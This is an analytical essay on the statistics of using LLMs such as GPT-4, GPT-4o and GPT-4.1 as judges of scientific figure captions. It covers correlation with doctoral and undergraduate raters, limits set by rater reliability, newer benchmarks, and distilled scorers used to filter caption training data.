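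Including very weak systems in a test can make a measure look more reliable than it is. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examined this in machine translation, where researchers correlate each system's average score with human judgments. For translation from English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 0.85 with outlying systems and 0.58 without them. A single bad system has less effect on correlations across individual captions than on correlations across a few system averages. Still, a third of the captions in SciCap-Eval came from TrOCR and the image-text version of Pegasus, and recalculating the 0.50 correlation without them would show how much it depends on those systems' poor captions.

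### Good captions and bad ones

Hsu and colleagues also wanted to know whether GPT-4 was better at picking out good captions or spotting bad ones. An ordinary correlation treats the step from first to second place the same as the step from fifth to sixth, so they replaced the ranks with their reciprocals, from 1 for the best caption and 1/2 for the second best down to 1/6 for the worst. This puts first and second place 0.5 apart but fifth and sixth only 0.03 apart, so the correlation depends mainly on whether the best caption gets a high score. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.391 with these reciprocal ranks.

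They then reversed the values, giving 1 to the worst caption and 1/6 to the best. The correlation was −0.492, negative because high values now stand for bad captions. Its size measures how well GPT-4 spotted the worst ones. A judge with the same overall correlation of 0.501 who was equally good at both ends would score about 0.44 on each measure. GPT-4 was about 0.05 below that for good captions and 0.05 above it for bad ones. With examples in the prompt, the correlations' sizes were 0.425 for good captions and 0.513 for bad ones.

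The researchers concluded from this that GPT-4 could help clean training data by detecting poor captions, and named this as their next step. The idea makes sense because a filter that removes the worst captions doesn't also have to find the best ones.

The selection of captions may partly explain the difference. Two of the Pegasus versions worked from nearly the same input and had almost identical ROUGE scores in the earlier study, so the top places may often have gone to captions that no judge could separate. The weaker systems' failures would have been easier to pick out. But something about GPT-4 itself must also have contributed, because the selection should have made bad captions easier for every judge, and some judges did no better on them. GPT-3.5 with examples scored 0.403 for good captions and 0.402 for bad ones, and the undergraduates scored 0.206 and 0.196.

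That contribution depended on the paragraphs. When GPT-4 had only the caption, its correlation was 0.193 for good captions and 0.078 in absolute value for bad ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. GPT-4 seems to have recognised bad captions largely because they didn't fit the text. That approach would work well on captions generated without knowledge of the paper, but an author's bad caption is more likely to be vague than unrelated to the paper.

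### One correlation from 600 rankings

Each doctoral student compared only the six captions for one figure at a time, but the reported sample size of 3,159 indicates that Hsu and colleagues calculated each correlation over all the captions together. Kendall's correlation, for example, is based on comparing pairs of captions. The 3,159 captions make almost five million pairs, of which at most 9,000 consist of two captions for the same figure. In more than 99.8% of the pairs, the "human preference" therefore comes from comparing ranks from two different figures, although no student compared those two captions.

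A rank only compares a caption with the others for the same figure. The best of six bad captions counts as 6 and the worst of six good ones counts as 1, so a judge that scores captions by their quality will appear to be wrong about both.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose GPT-4 scores six good captions for one figure 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4, and six poor captions for another figure 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, both in the same order as the student's rankings. Pearson's correlation is 0.96 within each figure, below 1 only because of the ties, but 0.46 over all twelve captions together.

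When every figure has a complete ranking, the relation between the two correlations is simple:

pooled r = r within figures × √(share of the judge's score variance that lies within figures)

A pooled correlation of 0.50 would correspond to 0.71 within figures if half of the variation in GPT-4's scores lay between figures, and to 0.53 if only a tenth did. Hsu and colleagues don't report this share, but under this formula the agreement within figures must be at least as high as the published value. The formula is slightly inexact for the real data because of the incomplete rankings.

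Pooling usually raises the correlation instead. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference ratings. The pooled correlation was 0.47, but among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Some prompts had better answers overall, and both GPT-5's scores and the reference ratings were generally higher for those prompts. That raised the pooled correlation without helping GPT-5 choose the best answer to each prompt. The SciCap-Eval rankings can't inflate the correlation this way because they average 3.5 for every figure, regardless of how good its captions are.

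*Ties Matter* (2023), a study of translation measures, distinguishes a correlation with no grouping, as in the caption study, from one that groups by item. Here, grouping by item would mean calculating a correlation for each figure and averaging the results. According to *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), any two ways of calculating the correlation can produce different rankings of the same evaluation measures, and the inconsistencies are greater when the grouping differs. For SciCap-Eval, grouping by figure would match how the students ranked the captions.

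But it would not make the data more informative about filtering. SciCap normally contains one author-written caption per figure, and a filter has to decide which figures have the better captions. The students' rankings don't directly measure this, and they would be the same whether GPT-4 could judge such differences perfectly or not at all.

### Undergraduates and doctoral students

One of the study's main claims is that GPT-4's scores agreed with the doctoral students' rankings more closely than the undergraduates' answers did, with Pearson correlations of 0.501 and 0.221 respectively. The comparison is not entirely direct, because the doctoral students ranked six captions side by side, while the undergraduates gave a coarse answer about each one.

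The coarse scale explains only a little of the gap. An undergraduate who answered "yes" to exactly the three captions that a doctoral student ranked highest would have a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking, so having only two effective answers lowers the maximum correlation by about an eighth. The loss would be greater if undergraduates found all six captions for a figure helpful, or none of them, because their answers would not rank the captions at all.

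The undergraduates were also instructed to read the caption and the figure image, with no mention of the paragraphs, while GPT-4 had the paragraphs and no image. Without the paragraphs, GPT-4's correlation was 0.158, lower than the undergraduates' 0.221, so its advantage over them came from having the paper's text. Undergraduates with the same text might have done much better.

SciBERT's results hint that the undergraduates' answers were also noisy. After fine-tuning on those answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.329 with the doctoral rankings, higher than the undergraduates' own. A model trained on thousands of answers can average out individual mistakes, which would explain the improvement. But the researchers tested SciBERT on only about 316 captions, a tenth of the total, so part of the difference may be due to chance. Two smaller LLaMA 2 models fine-tuned on annotations from the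 study did worse, with correlations of 0.164 and 0.183.

In their 2025 retrospective, Huang and colleagues summarise the study under a heading that says language models judge captions like PhD students and not like undergraduates. The 2023 paper doesn't report how closely GPT-4's scores matched the undergraduates' ratings. GPT-4's correlation with the doctoral students was 0.501 and the undergraduates' was 0.221, so the correlation between GPT-4 and the undergraduates could mathematically be anything from about −0.7 to 0.95.

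The retrospective also says that less experienced readers cared more about clear take-away messages, while experts prioritised numerical precision and technical detail. The original data fit this description poorly. Hsu and colleagues had the undergraduates mark whether each caption contained certain features, then correlated the features with both groups' judgments of helpfulness:

| The caption mentions | Doctoral students | Undergraduates |
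|---|---|---|
| Words that appear in the figure | 0.299 | 0.323 |
| The takeaway message | 0.195 | 0.479 |
| Visual characteristics, such as color or shape | 0.120 | 0.279 |
| Statistics or numbers | 0.110 | 0.227 |
| A relationship between elements | 0.089 | 0.378 |

Numbers had a correlation of only 0.110 with the doctoral rankings, the second lowest of the five features and less than half the value for undergraduates. Even the takeaway message correlated more strongly with the doctoral rankings. The retrospective can be defended in part, because "precision" may mean that the numbers are correct, and the study recorded only whether a caption contained any. Technical detail could also include the names of methods and axes. These count as words that appear in the figure, the feature most strongly linked to the doctoral rankings. But that link may partly reflect the bad systems, since a garbled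 caption is less likely to name anything in the chart.

The two columns are also hard to compare because the undergraduates marked the features themselves, on the same screen where they rated helpfulness. A student who liked a caption may have been readier to find a takeaway in it, which would raise every correlation in the undergraduate column. The earlier study by Huang and colleagues is consistent with this. Its expert raters also marked both takeaways and helpfulness, and the correlation between the two was 0.69, compared with 0.479 for the undergraduates. The experts rated only author-written captions, so the studies aren't strictly comparable. Even so, it's hard to argue that takeaways matter mainly to beginners when the strongest correlation comes from experts.

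### Fluent captions and false ones

None of the captions in SciCap-Eval came from a large language model. Huang and colleagues say this was deliberate, and cite later evidence that models sometimes favor their own writing. The exclusion kept that bias out of the results, but it also meant GPT-4 never had to compare several fluent, well-informed captions with different strengths.

Evidence on summaries, which closely resemble captions, suggests that model-written captions are harder to judge. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were better judges than the usual automatic measures but were inconsistent from one summarisation system to another. They warned that the scores could become misleading as the systems improved. The lack of model-written captions in the comparison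 with doctoral students hardly matters for cleaning the original SciCap, whose papers date from 2010 to 2020, but it matters much more when researchers use the same kind of judge to grade a new caption generator's output.

The study also didn't test whether GPT-4 could detect false statements. GPT-4 was prompted to rate usefulness, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate caption could receive a high rating. Suppose a caption for the invented tagger chart says that the two programs' curves meet at 50,000 training sentences, when they actually meet at 20,000. If the paragraphs give the right number, GPT-4 could detect the contradiction, although the prompt doesn't tell it to look for one. If they say only that the advantage disappears with enough data, the false caption is more specific than a vague but correct one and still fits the text, so only someone looking at the chart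 could tell that it was wrong.

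## How far do human raters agree with one another, and how do newer models compare?

GPT-4's Kendall correlation with the doctoral students' rankings was 0.401, close to the 0.427 between the two students whom Hsu and colleagues had rank the same ten figures. Most other caption studies found even less agreement between human raters.

### Agreement among caption raters

In *Summaries as Captions*, Huang and colleagues had three doctoral students in language processing rank three captions for each of 90 figures. Kim and colleagues asked three computer-vision experts to pick the best and worst of five captions for each of 91 figures, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kim and colleagues also reported the agreement among three judges in the 2024 SciCap competition with expertise in technical academic writing. These judges ranked four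 captions per figure in each of two tracks, one for long captions and one for short ones.

| Raters | Task | Figures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctoral students | Rank six captions | 10 | Kendall 0.427 |
| Three doctoral students | Rank three captions | 90 | Kendall 0.133, 0.148 and 0.274 |
| Three vision experts | Pick the best of five | 91 | Fleiss' kappa 0.154 |
| Three vision experts | Pick the worst of five | 91 | Fleiss' kappa 0.382 |
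| Three competition judges | Rank four, long track | 200 | Kendall 0.359 |
| Three competition judges | Rank four, short track | 200 | Kendall 0.110 |

The two students in the first row put 71% of caption pairs in the same order. Any two of the three in the second row did so for 57% to 64% of pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of how consistent model judges are, cites human agreement of 81% and 66% in two well-known comparisons of chatbot answers.

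The 0.427 correlation is imprecise because it comes from only ten figures, which gives it a sampling error of roughly plus or minus 0.2. It is also higher partly because SciCap-Eval included very weak systems. Huang and colleagues left out their weakest system, and the three remaining captions were close in quality, with average ranks of 1.92, 1.93 and 2.15. Such a narrow range lowers a correlation, an effect called range restriction, so the students in the two studies may have been equally careful. The lower correlations are probably a better guide to how far people agree about captions that are all fluent and on topic.

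Kim and colleagues' experts agreed more about the worst caption than about the best, with a kappa of 0.382 for the worst and 0.154 for the best. With five captions to choose from, these values mean that two experts picked the same worst caption at least 51% of the time and the same best caption at least 32% of the time. GPT-4 was also better at spotting bad captions than good ones on SciCap-Eval, so the task may partly explain the pattern.

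The Kendall correlation of 0.110 for short captions is doubtful. In that track, the authors' captions had an average rank of 1.52 and those of Kim and colleagues' system 1.74, while two other teams' captions averaged 3.18 and 3.56. These averages imply that the judges preferred one of the first two captions to one of the last two in about 94% of such comparisons. The average correlation among three judges must therefore be at least 0.38, however much they disagreed about the other comparisons. The published number, which the organisers supplied, may describe a single pair of judges or be a mistake.

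The correlation of 0.359 for long captions is consistent with the average ranks. The judges agreed on little except that Kim and colleagues' caption was the best. It won 91% of its comparisons, which would produce a correlation of about 0.34 even if the judges had ordered the other three captions at random.

### What the raters disagree about

Length is the most obvious source of disagreement. For the long-caption track, the competition's organisers chose figures whose author-written captions were shorter than the submitted ones, and the author-written captions had an average rank of 2.84 out of 4. For the short-caption track, they chose figures whose author-written captions were longer, and the average rank was 1.52. The two tracks used different figures and different submissions, so length may not explain the whole difference. Longer captions also didn't always rank higher, since two teams'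 long captions did no better than the shorter author-written ones.

Raters also differ in how much they care about length. Vision experts varied in how often they chose the short captions from Kim and colleagues' system as the best, but they rarely chose them as the worst. Kim and colleagues suggest that some experts wanted exhaustive detail, while others wanted a concise summary that would fit a paper's page limit.

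The intended audience matters too. In their account of the 2023 competition, Hsu and colleagues went back to the SciCap-Eval judgments and compared the two groups of students. Both groups preferred the authors' captions to those from the basic Pegasus model. Undergraduates, however, found the captions from a version trained only on long captions more useful than the authors' own, and doctoral students did not. (The original SciCap-Eval paper doesn't list such a version among its six sources, so the two descriptions of the data conflict.)

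Style caused a similar split in the 2025 competition. According to Huang and colleagues, teams successfully imitated the authors' style by automatic measures, but human judges often found the captions worse as a result and consistently preferred plain captions from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

More raters per caption would average out careless errors, but they wouldn't resolve differences in what readers want. If one reader gives a detailed caption a 6 and another, who wants brevity, gives it a 2, the average of 4 matches neither opinion, and a filter that uses it as the correct label relies on a compromise between two audiences.

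### Editors who preferred a model's captions

Raters can disagree about individual captions and still agree on which source is best overall, as did the three professional editors who preferred GPT-4V's captions to the authors' own. Hsu and colleagues hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site. One had a doctorate in comparative literature and more than ten years of editing experience, and the other two had backgrounds in theoretical astrophysics and neuroscience. For each figure, the editors ranked the author's caption and five machine-written ones by how well each would help a reader of the paper understand the figure's message.

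To control for length, Hsu and colleagues ran three rounds of 100 figures with different limits. With no limit, GPT-4V's captions averaged about 34 words and the authors' about 42. In the second round, which used only computer-science papers, they asked GPT-4V for at most 25 words, and the averages were almost equal, at 25.8 and 25.5. In the third, they told it not to exceed the length of the author's caption, but its captions averaged 44.6 words against the authors' 39.7, so GPT-4V had an advantage in length in the round meant to be strictest.

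All three editors preferred GPT-4V's captions in every round, with the authors' captions second. The first two rounds show that length wasn't the main reason. The editors made the same choice for papers posted between January and March 2024, which Hsu and colleagues selected because they should not have been in the model's training data.

The editors also left 1,123 comments, which one of the researchers sorted by theme. About 25% mentioned whether captions included detail, and 16% mentioned whether they included a takeaway message. In the third round, both shares were about 24%.

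The editors were unanimous, but the strength of their preferences varied widely. In a side test with 200 figures, they compared captions that GPT-4V wrote from the paper's text alone with captions it wrote from both the text and the image. One editor preferred the captions written with the image for 82.5% of figures, another for 66%, and the third for 56%, which is close to no preference.

Hsu and colleagues note that models may have beaten the authors only because the authors' captions are bad. The editors also weren't specialists in most of the eight fields covered, so a clearly stated finding could have impressed them even if a specialist would not have accepted it. The editors' rankings, like those in SciCap-Eval, also don't compare authors' captions across figures.

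### The limit that unreliable ratings set

If human ratings are inconsistent, even a perfect judge can't match them perfectly. Suppose that a rater's score for a caption has two parts:

score = T + E

T is the average score that a large group of similar raters would give the caption. E is the individual rater's departure from that average, whether through carelessness or personal taste. If E is unrelated both to T and to other raters' departures, the rater's reliability is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from T:

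R = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

R is also the correlation between two equally reliable raters, because T is all that their scores have in common. A perfect judge gives every caption exactly T. Its covariance with one rater's scores equals the variance of T, since E contributes nothing, so its correlation with that rater is:

r = variance of T / (standard deviation of T × standard deviation of the rater's scores) = √R

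If T and E have equal variance, reliability is 0.5. Two raters then correlate at 0.5 with each other, and a perfect judge correlates at 0.71 with either of them.

A judge without errors would agree with a person more closely than a second person does, because the second person's scores contain errors too. GPT-4's 0.401 is close to the two students' 0.427, which suggests that GPT-4 matched a doctoral student's ranking about as well as another student would have. If the students' underlying opinions follow a bell curve, a Kendall correlation of 0.427 between them would allow a perfect judge to reach about 0.58. Because the 0.427 comes from only ten figures, this limit could lie anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.73, so GPT-4 may have been close to it or well short of it.

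Averaging several raters raises the limit, because their departures partly cancel out. The average of k raters has this reliability:

R for k raters = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

When one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.75, and a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.87 with that average.

"Perfect" here means only that the judge reproduces the group's average opinion. If the whole group overrates long captions, T includes that preference, and so do the perfect judge's scores.

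### Newer judges on published figures

*SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 1,200 figures from 254 papers at four leading computer-science conferences. Sixteen trained annotators scored the figures, at least three per figure. The researchers didn't record the annotators' professional credentials and don't describe them as experts.

The annotators gave each figure up to five scores from 1 to 10. They scored its visual clarity, its layout, and how unlikely it was to mislead a careful reader. They also scored how well the caption and the paper's text about the figure matched what it shows, which Deng and colleagues call caption consistency and context consistency. The overall score is the average of the available scores. Unlike rankings, these scores allow comparisons between different figures.

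In the direct protocol, a model received the image, caption and text together and gave all the scores at once. In the staged protocol, the model first described the image and scored its clarity and layout, then examined the text without the image, and finally compared the two reports. Fixed rules then limited some of the scores and calculated the score for misleading readers. A third protocol added data from text-recognition software to the direct one. The table compares scores from some of the 29 combinations of model and protocol with the annotators' average overall score.

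| Judge | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, staged | 0.418 | 93.4% | 0.598 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8, staged | 0.424 | 93.1% | 0.588 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8, direct | 0.443 | 92.4% | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, direct | 0.448 | 92.0% | 0.565 |
| Always answering 8.13 | 0.565 | 87.9% | undefined |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, direct | 0.609 | 83.2% | 0.570 |
| GLM-4.6V, direct | 0.662 | 81.0% | 0.438 |

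The 93.4% is much less impressive given that always answering 8.13, the average score of all 1,200 figures, gets 87.9%. Papers at these conferences have already passed peer review, and most of their figures score near 8. The best judge did better than the constant answer on a net 66 figures. Its Spearman correlation of 0.598 is better evidence that it could tell good figures from bad, since giving every figure the same score doesn't rank them.

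Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro had the second-highest Spearman correlation of the eleven models in the direct protocol, but its scores fell within one point of the human rating less often than the constant did. Its average score was only 0.12 too low, so the problem was probably that its scores were too spread out. A different filter threshold could offset that.

The staged protocol's advantage in scores is small, and Deng and colleagues don't claim that it is statistically significant. The protocol made a larger difference to the explanations. Deng and colleagues split GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations for 100 figures into 300 claims for each protocol. The image, caption or text failed to support or contradicted 98 of the claims from the direct protocol, but only 14 from the staged protocol. A judge can evidently come close to the average human score while giving wrong reasons for it.

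The scores may also depend on details of the setup. Deng and colleagues reran the staged protocol on 120 of the figures with extended reasoning turned off and without the data from text-recognition and image-analysis software. GPT-5.6-Sol's mean absolute error was 0.746, worse than the constant answer's 0.565 on the full set, although the 120 figures may have been harder than average.

### Why 93.4% against 71.5% doesn't make the judge superhuman

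Two annotators' overall scores for the same figure were within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 93.4%, but always answering 8.13 without looking at the figure also easily exceeds 71.5%, so the model's higher rate isn't necessarily evidence of better judgment.

The two percentages measure different things, because the judge's score is compared with the average of at least three people's scores, while each person's score is compared with one other person's. Averages are easier to get close to because they are less extreme than individual scores. For one figure, the annotators gave caption consistency scores of 10, 9 and 6, which average 8.33. A judge that gave an 8 would be within one point of the average, but only one of the three pairs of annotators is within one point of each other.

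*Beyond correlation* (2024) describes a related effect: the more often people disagree, the better a random labeller looks by comparison. If two people choose different labels for an item, a label picked at random can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other, and it might match one of them.

A fair test would set one annotator aside and compare both that person and the model with the average of the remaining annotators. Deng and colleagues don't report this test for the models, but their Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for the overall scores allows a rough estimate. If 0.51 is one annotator's reliability, the average of three has a reliability of 0.76, and a fourth annotator's correlation with that average would be about √(0.51 × 0.76), or 0.62. A perfect judge would reach 0.87. By this estimate, GPT-5.6-Sol, at 0.598, would rank figures about as well as one trained annotator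 and clearly less well than a perfect judge. The human estimate is more likely too low than too high, because alpha also falls when some annotators are stricter than others, which doesn't affect a correlation within one person's scores.

### Consistency is not helpfulness

The overall score includes visual clarity and layout, which have nothing to do with the caption. On caption consistency alone, people agreed much less, with 52.5% of pairs within one point and an alpha of 0.49. Always answering 7.48, the average for this quality, came within one point of the mean rating for 53.2% of figures. GPT-5.6-Sol's mean absolute error in the staged protocol was 0.892, 18% lower than the constant's 1.092. For the overall score, the improvement was 26%. Deng and colleagues warn against treating such results as evidence of superhuman caption checking.

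They attribute most of the disagreement about captions to omissions, meaning that annotators differed over how much of the figure a caption should name. The annotators' written reasons partly support this. Among the 649 figures whose caption scores differed by three points or more, 435 had comments about omissions but none about contradictions, and 96 had comments about a mismatch between caption and figure. But omissions were also far more common in the whole set. Scores differed by three points or more for about 70% of the figures in each group, so annotators were about as likely to disagree over a mismatch as over an omission.

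Having the paper's text didn't improve agreement between annotators either. Pairs of annotators gave scores within one point of each other for 50.0% of captions when the paper had a paragraph about the figure and 59.5% when it didn't. This may be because the figures that authors discuss in the text are more complicated.

Even a judge that measured caption consistency perfectly might judge helpfulness poorly. For the invented chart of two taggers, the caption "Accuracy of the pre-trained tagger and the other tagger against number of training sentences" names everything in the chart correctly. It would deserve a high consistency score, but it leaves readers to work out which tagger is better and when. A caption can also score lower on consistency without being less helpful. One annotator gave a real caption a 6 because it didn't list language codes, even though they were already printed next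 to the points in the figure.

SciFigQual-Bench therefore can't replace a new test on the doctoral students' helpfulness rankings. No one appears to have published a retest of SciCap-Eval with current models, and the SciCap team's own retrospective from December 2025 cites only the 2023 comparison. Scoring the 3,600 captions again would be cheap. Measuring how close a new judge comes to the limit would cost more, because several doctoral students would have to rank the captions for the same figures, and for many more than ten figures.

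## How do caption scores become training labels, and does the earlier evidence cover them?

In two 2025 papers, Kim and colleagues used successors of GPT-4 to score captions, trained smaller models to imitate the scores, and used the smaller models to filter training data. They did this before SciCap-Eval had been repeated with newer judges, and neither paper compares the scores with human ratings of the same captions. Both cite the correlation of 0.5 from 2023 instead, and the later one describes the method's validity as "established in prior research".

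### Two filters

The earlier paper introduced MLBCAP, a system in which four language models each write a caption for a figure and GPT-4o picks the best one and edits it. To clean the training data, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o score 3,000 captions from 1 to 6. They fine-tuned LLaVA, a freely available model that accepts images, on these scores. Then they used LLaVA to score the whole training set and kept the captions it rated 5 or 6. They trained three of the four caption-writing models on those captions. The fourth, GPT-4o, had no extra training, but its prompt included ten captions scored 6 as examples.

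Kim and colleagues used the scores as one of several filters. They started with 360,340 training captions from SciCap and 394,005 from its extension, SciCap+. They removed duplicates and captions that didn't end in a full stop, had only one sentence or ran to more than 100 words. After they also removed the low-scoring captions, 135,935 were left.

Most of that reduction probably came from the rules about form. GPT-4o gave 75.7% of its 3,000 captions a 5 or a 6. A filter that kept the same share would have left about 273,000 captions, twice the final number, even if removing duplicates had left only as many as SciCap contributed. The one-sentence rule is especially strict. It would remove both invented captions for the tagger chart, the vague "Accuracy against training size." and the much better one that explains which tagger is more accurate and when, regardless of how LLaVA scored them.

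The second paper came from the 2025 SciCap competition, where teams tried to write captions in the style of a paper's authors. Ng, Hsu and colleagues (*LaMP-Cap*, 2025) had built the dataset for this task by picking one target figure at random from each paper in the enlarged SciCap that had at least two figures. Up to three other figures from the same paper, with their captions, serve as samples of the authors' style.

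GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 captions from the LaMP-Cap training set, which has 86,197 target figures. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, a small model that also accepts images, to imitate those scores. They then trained a larger Qwen model on the captions that the small model scored 3 or higher.

| | MLBCAP | Personalised-caption study |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| Captions scored by the judge | 3,000 | 3,000 |
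| Distilled scorer | LLaVA | Qwen-2.5-VL-3B |
| Scorer's agreement with the judge on 200 captions | Kendall 0.550 | Spearman 0.759, quadratic weighted kappa 0.754 |
| Filter threshold | 5 | 3 |
| Captions left | 135,935, after the other filters too | Not reported |

Neither paper explains its choice of threshold.

In the personalised-caption study, Kim and colleagues also trained a version of the generator that predicts a caption's quality score before writing the caption. This version learns to reproduce the scorer's scores, so every scoring error affects its training, including errors far from the threshold. The paper describes the scorer as "validated against GPT-4.1 assessments", which means only that its scores resembled those of GPT-4.1, the model it had learned from.

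### Three-quarters of the captions passed

GPT-4o's scores for the 3,000 MLBCAP captions were high:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 157 | 305 | 102 | 166 | 1,457 | 813 |
| Share | 5.2% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 48.6% | 27.1% |

Kim and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the training data contain low-quality captions, noting that only about 27% got the top score. But human raters have been much harsher than GPT-4o. In *Summaries as Captions*, Huang and colleagues rated only 46.1% of 399 author-written captions as helpful. No threshold on GPT-4o's scale would keep a similar share, since a threshold of 5 keeps 75.7% and a threshold of 6 keeps 27.1%. If the same share of GPT-4o's sample were helpful, at least 39% of the captions that scored 5 or higher would be unhelpful.

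The comparison may not hold, because the samples and questions were different. The human raters saw only line charts from computational linguistics, while GPT-4o's sample came from a collection that covers several fields and types of figure. The raters were also asked whether a caption had helped them, while GPT-4o rated how well it "could help readers understand the important information", which is an easier standard. The gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-4o is lenient, but only a comparison on the same captions could show how lenient.

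A lenient judge might be rewarding captions for naming things in the figure, though this is only a guess about GPT-4o. In the human ratings, 338 of the 399 captions included names, words or numbers from the figure, but only 74 stated its takeaway message. Naming things in the figure had a correlation of 0.21 with helpfulness, compared with 0.69 for stating the takeaway. A judge that gave a 5 to any caption that correctly names what the figure plots would pass most author-written captions, including many that readers didn't find helpful.

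### How well the small models copied the large ones

LLaVA's 0.550 and the small Qwen model's 0.759 can't be compared directly, because the first is a Kendall correlation and the second is a Spearman correlation. As a rule of thumb, Spearman's is one and a half times Kendall's, which would put LLaVA's Spearman correlation at 0.83. In GPT-4's results on SciCap-Eval, the ratio was about 1.22, which would put it at 0.67. Since 0.759 lies between these estimates, neither scorer is clearly the better copy.

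The quadratic weighted kappa is useful for checking the Qwen scorer because it penalises leniency. A scorer that had a correlation of 0.759 with GPT-4.1 but scored a point too high on average would have a kappa of about 0.61, if both sets of scores were about as spread out as GPT-4o's. The actual kappa, 0.754, is almost the same as the Spearman correlation, so a 3 from the scorer probably means about the same as a 3 from GPT-4.1.

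LLaVA's scores lack this reassurance, because Kim and colleagues report only Kendall's correlation for them. Those scores could all have been a point higher or lower, and the correlation would still be 0.550. A one-point shift would matter a great deal at a threshold of 5, since nearly half of GPT-4o's scores were exactly 5. LLaVA also had few examples from which to learn the boundary between 4 and 5. If all 3,000 scores were used to train it, only 166 of them were 4s, while 1,457 were 5s.

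The share of captions on which LLaVA and GPT-4o made the same keep-or-drop decision would be easier to interpret, as long as it came with a baseline. A scorer that gave every caption a 5 would keep them all and still match GPT-4o's decision on about 76% of them.

### From the scorer to a reader

All these coefficients compare one model with another. Neither study measured how well its distilled scorer agrees with human readers, and the known correlations only loosely limit what that agreement could be.

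Suppose that the 2023 correlation of 0.5 between GPT-4 and the doctoral students also holds for GPT-4.1. Correlations behave like the cosines of angles, so the law of cosines for triangles on a sphere relates any three of them, as *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains. For the scorer, the judge and people, it gives:

r(scorer, people) = r(scorer, judge) × r(judge, people) + c × √(1 − r(scorer, judge)²) × √(1 − r(judge, people)²)

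The value c is the correlation between the scorer's scores and the human ratings after subtracting from each what the judge's scores predict. If what remains of the scorer's scores is unrelated to the human ratings, c is 0 and the scorer's correlation with the human ratings is 0.759 × 0.5, or 0.38.

But c can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation could be anything from −0.18 to 0.94. *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives these limits by treating each correlation as the cosine of an angle. The third angle can't be larger than the sum of the other two or smaller than their difference. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and one of 0.759 to about 41 degrees, so the third angle must be between 19 and 101 degrees. If it is above 90 degrees, the correlation is negative.

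The scorer's correlation with people could therefore be zero or negative. According to R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1. Here the squares add up to 0.83. The scorer's correlation with the judge is 0.759, so the judge's correlation with people would have to exceed 0.65 to guarantee that the scorer's is positive too.

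A negative correlation is very unlikely, because the scorer's errors would have to run systematically against readers' judgments. Small departures from 0.38 in either direction are plausible. Training on thousands of scores can average out a judge's random errors, as may have happened with SciBERT and the undergraduates' answers. If c were just 0.21, the scorer would agree with readers as well as the judge does. But the scorer may also have learned a shortcut, such as favouring long captions, that the judge follows only loosely and readers don't share. If c were −0.2, the scorer's correlation with readers would be 0.27.

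This calculation is only an illustration, because the formula requires all three sets of scores for the same captions, and these correlations come from different captions and different judges. A smaller problem is that it mixes a Pearson correlation with a Spearman one, but this makes little difference here. With GPT-4's Spearman correlation of 0.491, the middle value is 0.37 and the limits are −0.19 and 0.94. For LLaVA, the same formula with Kendall correlations (0.550 and 0.401) gives limits of −0.54 and 0.99.

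Measuring a scorer's agreement with people directly requires only human labels that it hasn't trained on. *How2Everything* (2026) did this for how-to instructions written by language models. GPT-5 labelled 73,000 examples according to whether the instructions contained a failure, and a model with 8 billion parameters learned to imitate those labels. On a separate set with human labels, the small model agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time but with the majority of human raters only 80.5% of the time. Its agreement with people was similar on instructions they had marked as failures (79.6%) and on those they hadn't (81.4%), so it wasn't just repeating the more common answer. This scorer had about 24 times as many training labels as the caption scorers, yet its agreement with GPT-5 was still ten percentage points higher than its agreement with people.

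An older direct comparison suggests that charts may be harder than other images for small scorers. *Prometheus-Vision* (2024) tested a distilled judge for answers about images against human raters. The judge's scores correlated highly with human ratings on real-world images, but less well than GPT-4's and GPT-4V's on a benchmark whose images contained more text. The paper attributes this to the model's design and predicts that newer models will do better. Most scientific charts contain text, so the weakness would matter for caption scoring if it persists in LLaVA or Qwen.

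Distillation may also be less necessary than it was. *How2Everything* reports that evaluating 7,000 examples with GPT-5 costs around $15. At that rate, scoring all the LaMP-Cap training captions would cost about $185, and scoring all 476,389 captions in the enlarged SciCap would cost about $1,020, less than a third of what Hsu and colleagues spent on SciCap-Eval. Images and long paragraphs would increase the cost, but many research teams could still afford to use the judge's own scores as labels. Those labels would still contain the judge's errors, but they would avoid the errors a distilled model makes in copying the judge.

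Another option is to start from human opinion. *FigCaps-HF* describes a framework for generating figure captions that can incorporate feedback from experts in the field, aiming to match what readers prefer.

### What changed after 2023

The 0.5 also comes from a different task. The three studies use nearly the same prompt wording, but almost everything else differs.

The judge is a different model, and no one has yet published a comparison of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 with the doctoral students' rankings. Newer models are generally more capable, so they may well agree with the students more than GPT-4 did. But a more capable model could still be a stricter or more lenient judge, and strictness determines how many captions pass a fixed threshold.

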